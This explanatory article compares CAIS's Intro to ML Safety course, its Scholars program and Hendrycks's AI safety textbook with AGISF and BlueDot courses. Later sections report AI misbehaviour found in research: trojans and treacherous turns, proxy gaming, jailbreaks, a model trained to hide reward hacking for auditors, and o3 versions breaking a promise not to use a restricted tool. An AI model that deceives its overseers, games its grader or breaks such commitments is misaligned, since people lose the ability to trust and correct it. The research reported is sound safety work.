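# The Center for AI Safety's machine learning safety course, Scholars program and textbook as ways into AI safety

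## The three curricula and the reading course that came before them

AI safety is a research field that aims to prevent artificial intelligence from causing harm, including harm to whole societies. Between 2022 and 2024, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit directed by the computer scientist Dan Hendrycks, produced three curricula on the subject. Intro to ML Safety ("the course") is a set of lectures, readings and assignments for people who already know deep learning. ML Safety Scholars ("the Scholars program") paid undergraduates to study machine learning, deep learning and then the course in one summer. Hendrycks's textbook, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (2024), is for readers with no technical training.

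Machine learning (the "ML" in these names) is the branch of AI in which a program picks up patterns from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Deep learning, which underlies today's chatbots, is machine learning with neural networks of many layers. During training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the network's numerical weights, often billions of them, to reduce its errors. An existential risk, or x-risk, is a risk of human extinction or of permanently curtailing humanity's future. Many people came to AI safety because they believe advanced AI poses such a risk. A machine learning researcher may well not believe this, and CAIS designed the course with that reader in mind.

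### How newcomers started in 2021

At the start of 2021, newcomers to AI safety had no standard course to take. They usually started with a list of blog posts and papers, and could spend months or years trying to work out who was researching what, and why. In Cambridge, England, the only regular activity was a paper discussion group. Its members had large and haphazard gaps in their knowledge. It was unclear whether people needed to know machine learning to attend, and keen newcomers tended to drift away.

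Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, offered to put the reading in order. The result was a course called AGI Safety Fundamentals (AGISF). AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. The course was organised by EA Cambridge, a local group in the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good. Ten leaders of local AI safety groups tried the first version between January and March 2021, partly to prepare for leading discussions later. Ngo then revised the curriculum substantially.

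For the second round, in summer 2021, the organisers expected about 50 applications and received more than 250. They admitted 168 participants, recruited 28 facilitators, and formed groups of about five people with similar technical knowledge. Ngo opened with a talk on machine learning for participants new to the subject. Each week for seven weeks, participants read for about two hours and joined a 90-minute video discussion. They could then spend about ten hours over four weeks on an optional project of their own. Without the project, the programme took about 25 hours.

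AGISF had exercises, mostly longer questions to reflect on, but facilitators seldom asked about them, and many participants skipped them or got little from them. Participants valued the selection of readings and the weekly meetings that made them do the reading. A few found the readings abstract or philosophical and wanted more about current machine learning. Around 120 of the 168 participants attended at least three quarters of the discussions, a high rate for a free-standing online programme. The evidence on careers is weaker. Participants reported on average a 10% increase in their likelihood of going into AI safety, but only 83 returned the form, and they estimated their likelihood before and after the programme together, at the end.

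### What newcomers join in 2026

The nearest equivalent today is BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety*, a free 30-hour online course that participants take over six days or six weeks. Each of its six units consists of two to three hours of reading and writing and a two-hour discussion among about eight people, led by an AI safety expert. The topics include training models on human feedback, interpretability (the study of what happens inside a neural network), tests for dangerous behaviour, and "control", meaning ways to get useful work from a model that may not be trustworthy. Applicants need a basic grasp of how developers train language models, and BlueDot offers a two-hour primer to those without it. The scale has grown a great deal since 2021. BlueDot Impact says more than 10,000 people have gone through its courses since 2022.

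University groups run shorter versions. In MIT AI Alignment's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026), students meet weekly for eight weeks and have no work between meetings. Purdue University's *AI Safety Purdue Hosting 8-week course* (2026) describes a student group's course with half an hour of reading and an hour of discussion a week. Harvard's student group, AISST, runs an eight-week reading group called the *Introductory Technical AI Safety Fellowship* every semester and summer. Some organisers borrow their syllabus. *Intro to AI Safety Seminar (Spring 2026)* describes a plan to adapt two of BlueDot's.

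All of these keep AGISF's basic method of reading followed by small-group discussion, and none makes programming a regular part of the week.

### Why CAIS built another course

CAIS's 2022 launch post, *Announcing the Introduction to ML Safety Course*, credited Ngo's AGISF curriculum with filling a huge gap and recommended it above anything else for a conceptual overview of the field. It justified a new course by pointing to what AGISF did not attempt.

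No existing course introduced students to empirical safety research, in which people run experiments on machine learning models, and CAIS considered that a crucial part of the field. No course had the lectures, readings and assignments of an ordinary university class either, so a professor who wanted to teach the subject had no ready-made course to use. CAIS also objected that most existing material assumed readers were unusually open to the idea of existential risk from AI. It wanted to recruit machine learning researchers and thought it could not assume this of them.

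Evidence from AGISF's own side partly supports the complaint about subject matter. EA Cambridge listed machine learning training among the work the field still needed, and some of its participants had asked for that kind of material. CAIS also told prospective students that the two curricula overlapped little, so they would benefit whether or not they had taken AGISF. In *Announcing an Empirical AI Safety Program*, it told facilitators that someone who had taken AGISF had enough background in AI safety to lead a group but would have to learn much of the material week by week.

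The argument about sceptical readers is a sound basis for designing a course, but CAIS did not fully follow it when recruiting. AGISF's organisers had advertised through AI safety and effective altruism mailing lists. CAIS posted calls for participants on the effective altruism movement's forum, and one round, *Intro to ML Safety (Spring 2023)*, appeared in the course listings on the movement's main website. People who find a course there have usually come across the idea of x-risk already.

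The gap in format has since narrowed. UC San Diego's *DSC 291 Safety in Generative AI* (2025), for example, is a conventional class with eight homework assignments, a project and a final quiz. Students at a university that offers such a class can now get academic credit for learning much of what CAIS set out to teach, though the syllabus differs.

### From the Scholars program to the textbook

The Scholars program came first. *Introducing the ML Safety Scholars Program* (TW123, Dan H and colleagues, 2022) invited applications on 4 May 2022 for a start on 20 June. (TW123 and Dan H are forum handles, and Dan H is Hendrycks.) The program ran online for nine weeks, with an expected workload of 30 to 40 hours a week. Students spent the first five weeks on public machine learning and deep learning classes from MIT, the University of Michigan and New York University, at about three times the normal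 university pace. They then moved to Hendrycks's new safety material and a final project. CAIS also provided office hours, shared working sessions and a stipend of $4,500, or $4,000 for students who skipped the project. According to *ML Safety Scholars Summer 2022 Retrospective*, 63 students graduated. CAIS did not run the program again in 2023.

Hendrycks had worked on the safety material for eight months, and CAIS made it public online in 2022 while the Scholars were still testing it. That autumn CAIS offered it with facilitators for the first time, as a scaled-down successor to the Scholars program. This version ran for eight weeks from 26 September. CAIS asked participants for at least five hours a week and paid $1,000 on completion to those eligible to work in the United States. One track was for people new to AI safety, and the other was for those who already knew the arguments about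 existential risk and wanted to see the experimental work.

Two more online rounds followed in 2023, each of eight weeks and each with a $500 stipend:

- The spring round ran from 20 February to 21 April. CAIS asked for at least five hours a week: about an hour of recorded lectures, one to two hours of reading, one to two of written assignments and an hour of discussion.
- The summer round ran from 12 June to 14 August. The estimate rose to between five and ten hours, with more time for lectures and reading and a discussion of an hour and a half. CAIS also put the entry requirement more bluntly, as a solid background in deep learning.

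CAIS probably changed the hours after seeing how long the material takes, since it had already warned in autumn 2022 that an hour of lecture takes more than an hour to digest. In its review of the year, the Center for AI Safety (2023) reported about 100 students, researchers and engineers across the two cohorts. AGISF admitted more people in one summer, as one would expect, since CAIS's course had a much higher bar for entry.

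By then CAIS was preparing a textbook for a wider public. It came out in 2024, free online and in print from Taylor & Francis, and CAIS has since run a facilitated online course around it. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) announced a free introductory course on Coursera in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, an October issue of the CAIS newsletter. The course is an abridged and updated version of the textbook, in three modules.

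### Whether the course is still alive

The course is still available, but CAIS appears to have stopped teaching it, and the last round it seems to have advertised was in summer 2023. In December 2025 the Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Field Building* page still listed the course and its facilitated version among resources for students. A copy of the course's website from 20 March 2026, saved in Longterm Wiki's *Intro to ML Safety Course*, had the full syllabus and a form for people interested in the "next semester". The form is weak evidence that CAIS plans another round, because such forms can stay up for years.

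Other signs also suggest neglect. In November 2026, the Center for AI Safety's home page promoted the Coursera course and the textbook's course but didn't mention Intro to ML Safety. Ecosyste.ms' *Introduction to ML Safety*, an entry in a public index of software projects, listed the last change to the course website's code as almost two years old. The entry was about ten months out of date, and the slides and assignments are stored elsewhere, so CAIS may have made changes that it missed. Even so, the course contrasts sharply with the reading groups. Between spring and summer 2026, MIT AI Alignment revised its interpretability unit to add newer topics, including models' awareness that they are being tested.

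For someone starting now, the course is a free self-study resource, without the discussion group, deadlines or stipend that participants had in 2022 and 2023.

### The four compared

| | AGISF (summer 2021) | The course | The Scholars program | The textbook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended reader | People new to AI safety, with or without technical training | People who know machine learning and want to do empirical safety research | Undergraduates who want to do such research later | Students, practitioners and general readers |
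| Prerequisites | No machine learning needed | Deep learning; multivariate differential calculus; linear algebra or introductory statistics | Programming; differential calculus; linear algebra or introductory statistics | No technical background |
| Weekly hours | About 3.5 for 7 weeks, then an optional 10-hour project | 5 to 10 for 8 weeks in the facilitated rounds | 30 to 40 for 9 weeks | Reader's own pace; about 5 in the facilitated course |
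| Coding | Only in some optional projects | Yes | Yes | None in the book |
| Graded work | None | Required written and coding homework in the facilitated rounds | Assignments in all three parts, plus a final project | None in the book; a project in the facilitated course |
| Cost or stipend | Free book for each applicant | Free; stipend of $1,000 (2022) or $500 (2023) in the facilitated rounds | Stipend of $4,500, or $4,000 without the project | Free online; print edition for sale |
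| Status in late 2026 | BlueDot's course and university groups fill its role | Free for self-study; no sign of a facilitated round since summer 2023 | Ran in summer 2022; not repeated in 2023 | Online and in print, with a new abridged version on Coursera |

The textbook explains in general terms how modern AI systems work, then draws on engineering, economics and other fields to discuss the risks to society and what governments and companies might do about them. CAIS calls it non-technical. Despite the similar titles, it is not a machine learning course or a newer edition of Intro to ML Safety. A reader who finishes it will not have trained a model or written any code, and would still need a deep learning class before starting that course.

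## What the ML Safety course teaches, and one participant's objections

Intro to ML Safety borrows its organising idea from industrial safety. The owners of a chemical plant can reduce the danger of a leak by using milder chemicals, building far from towns or giving workers protective clothing. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, use this case to explain the equation on which the course rests:

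Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

A hazard is a source of danger, and its size depends on how probable and severe it is. Exposure is how much contact people have with the hazard, and vulnerability is how easily that contact harms them. The course has a unit on each of four research areas, which Hendrycks and Mazeika match to these factors. The table adds the lectures and coding assignments from *Announcing the Introduction to ML Safety Course* and *Schedule*, the syllabus on the course's website in early 2023.

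| Unit | Factor it targets | Lectures | Coding assignments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Vulnerability | Deliberate attacks; rare and extreme events | Adversarial robustness |
| Monitoring | Exposure | Anomaly detection; calibration; transparency; trojans; emergent behaviour | Anomaly detection; trojan detection |
| Alignment | Hazard | Honesty; power aversion; machine ethics | Machine ethics |
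| Systemic safety | All three | Forecasting; cyberdefence; cooperative AI | None |

For example, suppose an AI model has a 0.1 probability of developing a serious fault this year, and the fault could do 100 units of damage. Half of a company's work passes through the model, so exposure is 0.5. Later checks prevent 60% of the damage, so vulnerability is 0.4. The risk is 0.1 × 100 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 2 units. If monitoring lets staff divert half of that work in time, exposure falls to 0.25 and the risk falls to 1 unit.

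Hendrycks and Mazeika say the multiplication sign in the equation "merely indicates interaction", and nobody can measure exposure to a deceptive model on a scale from 0 to 1. The equation is more useful as a reminder that people can reduce a risk even when they cannot remove the hazard.

Hendrycks and Mazeika also give a version that divides the product by the ability to cope. Nobody recovers from extinction, so the divisor is zero and the risk is infinite. This explains why they treat existential risks separately, but the infinite result follows from the definition and is not evidence that AI poses such a risk.

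### How accidents happen

The safety engineering unit covers several models of accidents. In the Swiss cheese model, every safeguard is a slice with holes, and harm gets through only where the holes line up. If three safeguards each miss one fault in ten, and they fail independently, only one fault in a thousand gets past all of them. If the same weakness defeats all three, one in ten still gets through. Adding layers helps most when the layers fail for different reasons.

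Failure modes and effects analysis is an older method, in which engineers list the ways a system can fail and rank them by severity, probability and ease of detection. In both models, causes run in a line from an initial fault to the accident. Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that this is wrong for complex systems, where causes feed back on one another and several may act at once, so an investigator who works backwards to a single "root cause" will miss most of them.

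Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months, killing 346 people. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021), the course's first assigned reading, traces the unsafe design to competition with other manufacturers, shortcuts on safety and pressure on inspectors. An investigation that stopped at the faulty part would leave these causes in place.

The course's alternative is STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), developed by the engineer Nancy Leveson. Investigators using STAMP look at everything that should have kept the system within safe limits, from regulators and managers to operators and software, and work out why those controls failed. This lets them explain accidents in which every component worked as designed.

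The unit ends with black swans, which are extreme events without precedent. Losses in financial crashes, unlike people's heights, don't cluster around an average, and a few of the largest can outweigh all the rest. Such "long-tailed" distributions often arise when the effects of different causes multiply instead of adding up. Past averages are then a poor guide, because the worst event may not have happened yet. In the 2010 Flash Crash, automated trading systems overreacted to one another and wiped out a trillion dollars of stock value in minutes.

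### Adversarial robustness

An image classifier may label a picture of a cat correctly, then label it as something else with high confidence after an attacker makes changes too small for a person to see. Random noise of the same size seldom has this effect, because it isn't chosen to push the model in one direction.

A simplified case shows why this works. Suppose a classifier multiplies each of 10,000 pixel values by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01 and adds the results. An attacker who shifts every pixel by 0.02, up or down to match the sign of its weight, moves the total by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 2. Random shifts of that size would mostly cancel out, and would typically move the total by about 0.02.

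In the standard set-up, x is the image, y the correct label, θ the model's weights and δ the attacker's change. The loss, L, measures how wrong the model is. The attacker may change each pixel by at most ε and looks for the δ that makes the loss as large as possible. The usual method is projected gradient descent (PGD). The attacker works out whether increasing or decreasing each pixel's value would raise the loss, changes every pixel slightly in that direction, trims any total change larger than ε back to ε, and repeats.

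Adversarial training makes this attack part of the training process. The developer tries to solve:

minimise over θ the average, across training examples, of [the maximum over |δ| ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y)]

For each batch of images, the developer first runs PGD against the current model, which is the attacker's problem inside the brackets. The developer then holds the altered images fixed and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on them, which is the problem outside the brackets. The next batch needs a fresh attack because the model has changed. Ten steps of PGD add roughly ten passes through the network to every update, so this kind of training takes much more compute.

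It also comes without a guarantee, because PGD finds a strong attack but not always the worst one. The course therefore also covers robustness certificates, which prove that no change within a stated limit will alter the model's answer. But a real attacker may ignore that limit. Someone who writes malware, for example, only has to get it past the detector, and it doesn't have to resemble any harmless program. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore warn researchers against concentrating too heavily on small perturbations.

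### Anomaly detection

An anomaly detector flags inputs unlike those in a model's training data, so that a person can step in or the system can switch to something safer. The course starts with the method from *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016).

A classifier produces a raw score for each possible label. The softmax function turns these into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing by the total, so that they add up to 1. Hendrycks and Gimpel take the largest probability as a sign of how familiar the input is, since it tends to be higher for examples the model gets right than for mistakes and unfamiliar inputs. The anomaly score is 1 minus this probability, so it is 0.1 if the top label gets 0.9 and 0.6 if the top label gets only 0.4. Any such classifier already computes these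 probabilities, so the method is a natural baseline for more elaborate detectors.

Researchers usually grade a detector by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen anomaly scores higher than a randomly chosen normal input. Suppose three normal inputs score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, and two anomalies score 0.3 and 0.9. The score of 0.9 is higher than all three normal scores, and 0.3 is higher than two of them. The detector therefore ranks five of the six possible pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing would average 0.5, and a perfect detector scores 1.

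A detector with a respectable AUROC can still raise many false alarms, and operators who hear too many start to ignore them. To catch both anomalies in this example, an operator has to flag everything that scores 0.3 or more, including one of the three normal inputs. So the course also teaches FPR95, the share of normal inputs that a detector wrongly flags when it is set to catch 95% of anomalies.

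The baseline can fail because softmax probabilities add up to 1 whatever the input, so a network trained only on cats and dogs may confidently label a picture of static as a dog. In a later technique called outlier exposure, developers also train the network on unrelated images to make it less confident about them.

### The rest of the syllabus

The other monitoring lectures cover other ways to detect problems. A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often it is right. For example, when it gives a 70% chance of rain, it should rain 70% of the time. Transparency means inspecting how a model reaches its answers, for instance with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affected the result. According to a lecture slide, many such tools make attractive pictures that explain little.

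Trojans are hidden behaviours that an attacker plants by tampering with the training data. A face-recognition system might work normally except when someone wears a particular piece of jewellery. CAIS included the topic mainly because methods for finding trojans may also help detect a "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well until it can safely stop. The last monitoring lecture covers abilities and goals that appear without anyone programming them, including proxy gaming, where a model scores well on a flawed measure of success without doing what its designers wanted.

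The alignment unit calls a model honest if its statements match its internal representations and truthful if its statements are correct, so a model can be honest but mistaken. The machine ethics lecture introduces the main moral theories, then datasets and text-based games for testing whether models can apply those theories. The power aversion lecture had slides but no recording in early 2023.

Systemic safety is about using machine learning to improve forecasts, defend computers and help AI systems cooperate. The closing unit, on existential risk, covers weapons, deception, highly persuasive AI and "value lock-in", in which one group's values become permanent. It also teaches that researchers should avoid work whose main effect is to make AI more capable.

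Students write code for only part of the course. In the robustness assignment they implement several adversarial methods, and separate assignments cover detecting anomalies and detecting trojans. For machine ethics, they use transparency tools to find inconsistencies in language models trained to make moral judgements. In the summer 2023 facilitated round, participants had to complete only two of four listed coding assignments. The list included a deep learning review but not the trojans assignment. Two assignments are useful practice, but not much for a course meant to lead into experimental research.

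### An engineer's objections

About a month after the course opened in 2022, an engineer from the oil and gas industry published a critical review, *My Thoughts on the ML Safety Course*. The engineer had watched the lectures and browsed the review questions but had never worked in machine learning, and warned that some complaints might rest on misunderstandings. The review is therefore better evidence of how the lectures come across to a newcomer than of whether the techniques work. The engineer praised the accident models, which were familiar from industry. Thomas Woodside, who had helped create parts of the course, replied within the text.

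One complaint was that the four areas overlap. *My Thoughts on the ML Safety Course* describes an opening slide that shows them as slices of Swiss cheese, and the engineer doubted that systemic safety was a barrier. Woodside answered that some of it is, such as stopping attackers from stealing or taking over a model. That answer applies to security but not to forecasting. The engineer also thought an alarm reveals a hazard without reducing anyone's exposure to it. Woodside replied that an anomaly detector could stop people from using a system in dangerous conditions, which is right if someone or something acts on the alarm.

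He did not answer the engineer's question about where robustness ends and alignment begins. A model can clearly be robust without being aligned, since it can resist every attack while pursuing a bad goal, but other cases are harder to classify. In one experiment, researchers trained a simulated mouse in mazes where the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When they moved the cheese, the mouse still headed for the corner. A reader of the launch post recommended the paper on this type of failure, and CAIS put it under monitoring for the time being. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* also places honesty under monitoring, while the course teaches it under alignment. The engineer was right that the boundaries are blurred, but this does little harm if students treat the areas as a reading order.

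The engineer also doubted that methods for image classifiers would carry over to much more powerful systems. Woodside agreed, and claimed only that the methods give insight into what general robustness requires. The engineer's worry about anomaly detection was that a very general system may have no clear boundary between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Woodside replied that a detector trained on one set of outliers can recognise others, which is true but does not address that worry.

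Woodside had a better answer to the objection that safety methods simply make models more capable. Adversarially robust models tend to be less accurate on ordinary images, so their robustness does not come from greater general capability. He conceded that anomaly detection is somewhat more closely tied to capability. Hendrycks and Mazeika find that more accurate image models are usually better at detecting anomalies, but some methods improve detection without raising accuracy.

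The engineer said the same of calibration. Woodside did not respond to that point, but the course material contains an answer. Developers can often improve calibration by dividing all of a classifier's raw scores by one constant. This makes its probabilities more or less extreme but never changes which label ranks highest, so accuracy stays the same.

Later research partly supports the broader suspicion. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared dozens of models and found that scores on many safety benchmarks closely track general capability. This does not refute Woodside's defence of adversarial robustness, but students cannot assume that a higher score on a safety benchmark means progress on safety.

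The engineer's last major complaint was that the x-risk unit quoted famous people and gave few concrete accounts of how today's systems could lead to catastrophe. Woodside said the unit would be finished by the end of the autumn. CAIS partly followed through, adding a lecture by early 2023 arguing that natural selection favours AIs over humans, and assigning a long reading on catastrophic risks by that summer.

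A commenter who liked the review defended the course's restraint about x-risk. The commenter wrote that some students already worry about x-risk, while others care only about the technical content and might leave if every lecture came back to the topic of extinction. Those students might also think they had to accept the x-risk arguments before working on the problems. The engineer answered that it would be better to drop the x-risk chapter than to keep one that did not engage with the arguments.

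The commenter's defence fits CAIS's aim of reaching sceptical researchers and is a good reason to keep x-risk out of the lecture on PGD. But it doesn't justify leaving out how a method for images might apply to stronger systems, which both groups would want to know. CAIS eventually found a sensible solution. It left the technical lectures largely as they were and, in four of the eight weeks of the summer 2023 round, assigned part of a separate post linking the research areas to x-risk.

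### How the material has aged

The course's dependence on image classifiers is a bigger problem in 2026 than in 2022, because so much safety research now concerns language models. The min-max reasoning still applies to "jailbreaks", prompts designed to make a chatbot break its rules, but jailbreaks aren't limited to small changes. The early-2023 syllabus also has no lecture devoted to training models on human feedback or to tests for dangerous behaviour, both of which BlueDot teaches. CAIS may have left out human feedback on purpose, since Hendrycks and Mazeika warned that training on users' preferences can make models more capable in general.

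The course's safety engineering material has lasted better. The engineer fairly complained that the course introduced STAMP but never applied it, though the method has since proved relevant. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) applied STPA, a hazard analysis method based on STAMP, to advanced AI and found that it can identify causes that less structured methods may miss. He also found that the leading AI companies did not describe any such structured approach in detail.

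The link between trojans and deception also looks stronger now. The engineer could not see what poisoned data had to do with an AI that hides its aims, and Woodside suggested that a planted trigger was "perhaps similar" to a treacherous turn. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released a language model trained to exploit flaws in its reward system while concealing this, as a test for people who audit models. Much as in the trojan assignment, researchers plant a known fault and see whether others can find it. The concern is also no longer only hypothetical, since OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports behaviour consistent with scheming in controlled tests of several leading models.

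Proxy gaming offers the clearest comparison between the course and current research. The 2022 lecture proposed comparing a model's behaviour with that of a trusted model and treating a large difference as a warning. The engineer asked whether this merely measured how well the programmer had specified the goal. Woodside sensibly replied that the true standard, such as the opinion of a large group of people, may be expensive to consult, while training uses a cheaper substitute. It would therefore be valuable to detect when the two diverge without consulting the true standard each time.

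*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) covers a case that this detector could miss, in which a model cares only about what its grader (the process that scores its answers) rewards. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, such a model behaves exactly like a well-intentioned one, so comparing it with a trusted model reveals no difference.

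They solve this by changing what the model believes. They train two copies of it on invented documents. One copy's documents describe a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and company leaders who want honesty. The other copy's documents reverse these preferences. If the copies' behavior then differs in line with what their documents say the grader rewards, the model is following the grader.

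The team tested versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of training, before any safety training. In one test, the model promises a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then finds it needs the tool to finish. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), reports that a late version broke its promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

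To check the method, the team trained three other models to favour the user, the grader or the company's leaders. On short programming tasks, the measurement correctly identified whom each model favoured. The o3 results come from a training run without safety training, so they do not give the rate for publicly used models. They do show that the course was right to teach proxy gaming in 2022, when the engineer found the idea of detecting it strange. But a student who relies only on the lecture will learn a detection method that can fail when a model has learned to please its grader.

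## What the textbook teaches and who has used it

The coding assignments in Intro to ML Safety teach students how to attack, inspect or repair individual models. In the textbook, Hendrycks argues that AI could end in catastrophe even if every system did what its owner wanted, because competition can push companies and governments into risks that all of them would rather avoid. He compares this to a Californian forest where the trees average more than 350 feet, because each has to outgrow its neighbours to reach the light. If every tree were 200 feet shorter, they would all get the same light with far fewer resources, but a tree that stayed short on its own would be shaded by the others.

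The book has eight chapters in three parts. The first part describes the main catastrophic risks and explains how modern AI works. The second part, on safety, covers individual AI systems, safety engineering and complex systems. The third covers machine ethics, collective action and governance. Hendrycks devotes 84 pages to collective action and 61 to the technical problems of individual systems.

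### Four sources of catastrophic risk

The opening chapter sorts the risks by where they come from, and each source leads to a later chapter.

| Source | Examples | Later chapter |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Bioterrorism; persuasive AI; a small group using AI to concentrate power | Governance |
| AI race | Companies cutting corners on safety; militaries automating warfare | Collective Action Problems |
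| Organisational risks | Accidents at a developer with a weak safety culture | Safety Engineering |
| Rogue AIs | Systems that game their objectives, seek power or deceive people | Single-Agent Safety |

Hendrycks calls the match between sources and chapters loose, and many cases do involve more than one source. For example, if a careless company lets someone steal a powerful model, an organisational failure becomes a case of malicious use.

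The chapter also describes concretely how AI could lead to catastrophe, which the engineer found the ML Safety course rarely did. In one of the book's scenarios, a "flash war", several countries let AI systems retaliate against attacks without waiting for a person. One system mistakes something harmless for an attack and responds, the others respond to that, and the fighting escalates faster than anyone can stop it. Hendrycks adds that a human in the loop may not help much, because a soldier would have to disobey the system's instruction to retaliate.

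### Why developers who prefer safety may still race

Hendrycks bases his account of races on the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which the police question two suspects separately and offer each a deal for informing on the other. He likens the companies that rushed out the first chatbots to a suspect who informs. The table below replaces the suspects with two AI developers and keeps his numbers, which are years in prison in the original but here stand for losses of any kind. The first number in each pair is developer A's.

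| | B is careful | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | −1, −1 | −8, 0 |
| A rushes | 0, −8 | −3, −3 |

If B is careful, A loses 1 by being careful too and nothing by rushing, so A rushes. If B rushes, A loses 8 by being careful and 3 by rushing, so A still rushes. B reasons the same way, so both rush and lose 3. Both would lose only 1 if both were careful, but neither can reduce its loss by changing only its own choice. Game theorists call this outcome a Nash equilibrium.

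The order of the payoffs makes rushing better for each developer whatever the other does, so neither has made a mistake. The result also assumes that each cares only about its own losses, that the two can't make a binding agreement, and that they play once.

Hendrycks's first remedy is to change the payoffs, for instance through regulation. If rushing carries a penalty of 3, a developer that rushes alone loses 3 instead of nothing, so it does better to stay careful as long as the other developer does. But if both rush, each loses 6, and a developer that switched to caution alone would lose 8. Mutual caution and mutual rushing are therefore both stable, and which one the developers reach depends on what each expects the other to do. The penalty must exceed 5 for caution to be the better choice whatever the other developer does.

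Fear of catastrophe can work like a penalty for rushing. A developer that thinks its own rushing is dangerous enough would prefer to be careful if its rival is careful, so it is no longer in a Prisoner's Dilemma. It may still race if it expects the rival to rush, because its own restraint would then remove only part of the danger. This probably describes a safety-minded company better than the Prisoner's Dilemma does.

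The second remedy is altruism. Hendrycks says that agents who valued each other's payoffs as much as their own would converge on cooperation, but his numbers don't guarantee this. If B rushes, the two together lose 8 when A is careful and 6 when A rushes, so even a perfectly altruistic A would rush. Altruism makes mutual caution stable, but the developers could still both rush, so they also need some reason to trust each other.

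Repeated rounds can give a developer a reason to stay careful. Suppose a developer that rushes expects its rival to rush in every later round. A developer loses 1 point a round by staying careful, while rushing loses it nothing in the first round and 3 points in each round afterwards. If w is the chance of another round, staying careful loses less when 3w is greater than 1, so the chance has to be above one in three. Cooperation breaks down if both sides know which round is the last, because nobody can punish a betrayal in that round, and so neither has a reason to hold back in the round before it. A race to build a decisive technology may well have a last round. Punishment also depends on seeing what the rival did, and Hendrycks says it is hard to verify how others are developing AI.

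For larger groups he uses a free-rider model. Each developer gains b if the others contribute to safety, and loses c if it contributes itself. If b is 5 and c is 2, a contributor ends up with 3 and a free rider with 5 when the others contribute. If nobody else does, a contributor ends up with −2 and a free rider with 0. Free riding is better in both cases, but only because one developer's contribution in the model is too small to affect b. That assumption fits voters in a national election better than advanced AI, where a handful of companies lead and one company's caution could noticeably lower the total risk.

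Hendrycks's example of cooperation between developers is a clause in OpenAI's charter. OpenAI promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that came close to building AGI, and to help it instead. In the game's terms, this promise matters only if OpenAI would lose something by breaking it.

### The 33% figure, and races between states

In another model in the chapter, two companies bid for a prize by accepting risk. The one that tolerates more risk wins, provided that the catastrophe doesn't happen. Hendrycks reports that the two will accept a 33% chance of an outcome as bad as the prize is good. He then suggests that companies desperate to survive might accept a 33% chance of existential catastrophe.

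He doesn't derive the figure, but a simple break-even calculation gives the same answer. Let the prize be worth X, give each company an even chance of winning it, and let p be the probability of catastrophe. Each company then expects

(1 − p) × X/2 − p × X

which is zero when p is 1/3. If the catastrophe is twice as bad as the prize is good, the break-even risk falls to 20%, and if it is ten times as bad, to about 5%. So the 33% depends on companies treating extinction as no worse than losing the prize is good to win, and it isn't a forecast of what real companies would do. Hendrycks does call this a toy model, though he also warns that companies that underestimate the danger could go beyond 33%.

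Two states may race to build weapons even when neither wants to attack, which Hendrycks calls the security dilemma. One country sees that another has better weapons and builds more of its own. The other takes this as a threat and does the same. His example is the nuclear arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union. The process can also run in reverse. He suggests that a country that strictly regulates its own AI companies credibly signals to others that it would keep to an international standard.

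### What a reader gains and loses

Governance is the textbook's largest addition to the material in the ML Safety course. Hendrycks explains, for example, why regulators might control AI through computer chips. Chips are physical objects that can be counted, and only a few firms can make the most advanced ones, whereas anyone can copy data or an algorithm. He also notes that legal liability has limits. If someone used an AI model to start a pandemic that killed one person in 100, the damages could reach tens of trillions of dollars, far more than the developer could pay.

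The ethics chapter goes well beyond the course's single lecture on the subject. In one example, a murderer asks Alex where his friend is hiding. Alex gives utilitarianism, which approves of lying here, a 60% chance of being the right moral theory. He gives 30% to deontology, which forbids the lie, and 10% to contractarianism, which mildly approves. He could simply follow the theory he finds most likely, and lie. Or he could score how strongly each theory feels about the lie, at +500, −1,000 and +100, and weight the scores by their probabilities:

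0.6 × 500 − 0.3 × 1,000 + 0.1 × 100 = +10

This narrowly favours lying. If deontology's score were −1,100, the total would be −20 and Alex should tell the truth. Hendrycks warns against trusting such a small margin. He prefers a "moral parliament", in which imagined delegates for each theory bargain and then vote. He suggests that AI systems could one day simulate one.

The book also has a chapter on complex systems, which explains why it is hard to predict how AI systems and the societies that use them will respond to outside pressure. The technical chapter keeps the course's four research areas but moves trojans and proxy gaming from monitoring to robustness, which somewhat supports the engineer's complaint that the boundaries between the areas are blurred.

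The textbook leaves out practice. Readers learn what an adversarial example is but never work through the mathematics of the attack or run one. Hendrycks uses few formulas and says readers can follow the main points without them. The chapters end with recommended reading, and the book's website has videos, slides and quizzes, but readers get no training in analyzing a research paper. Leaving out practice makes sense for a civil servant or a law student, but not for someone who wants to run experiments.

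### How "time-tested" the frameworks are

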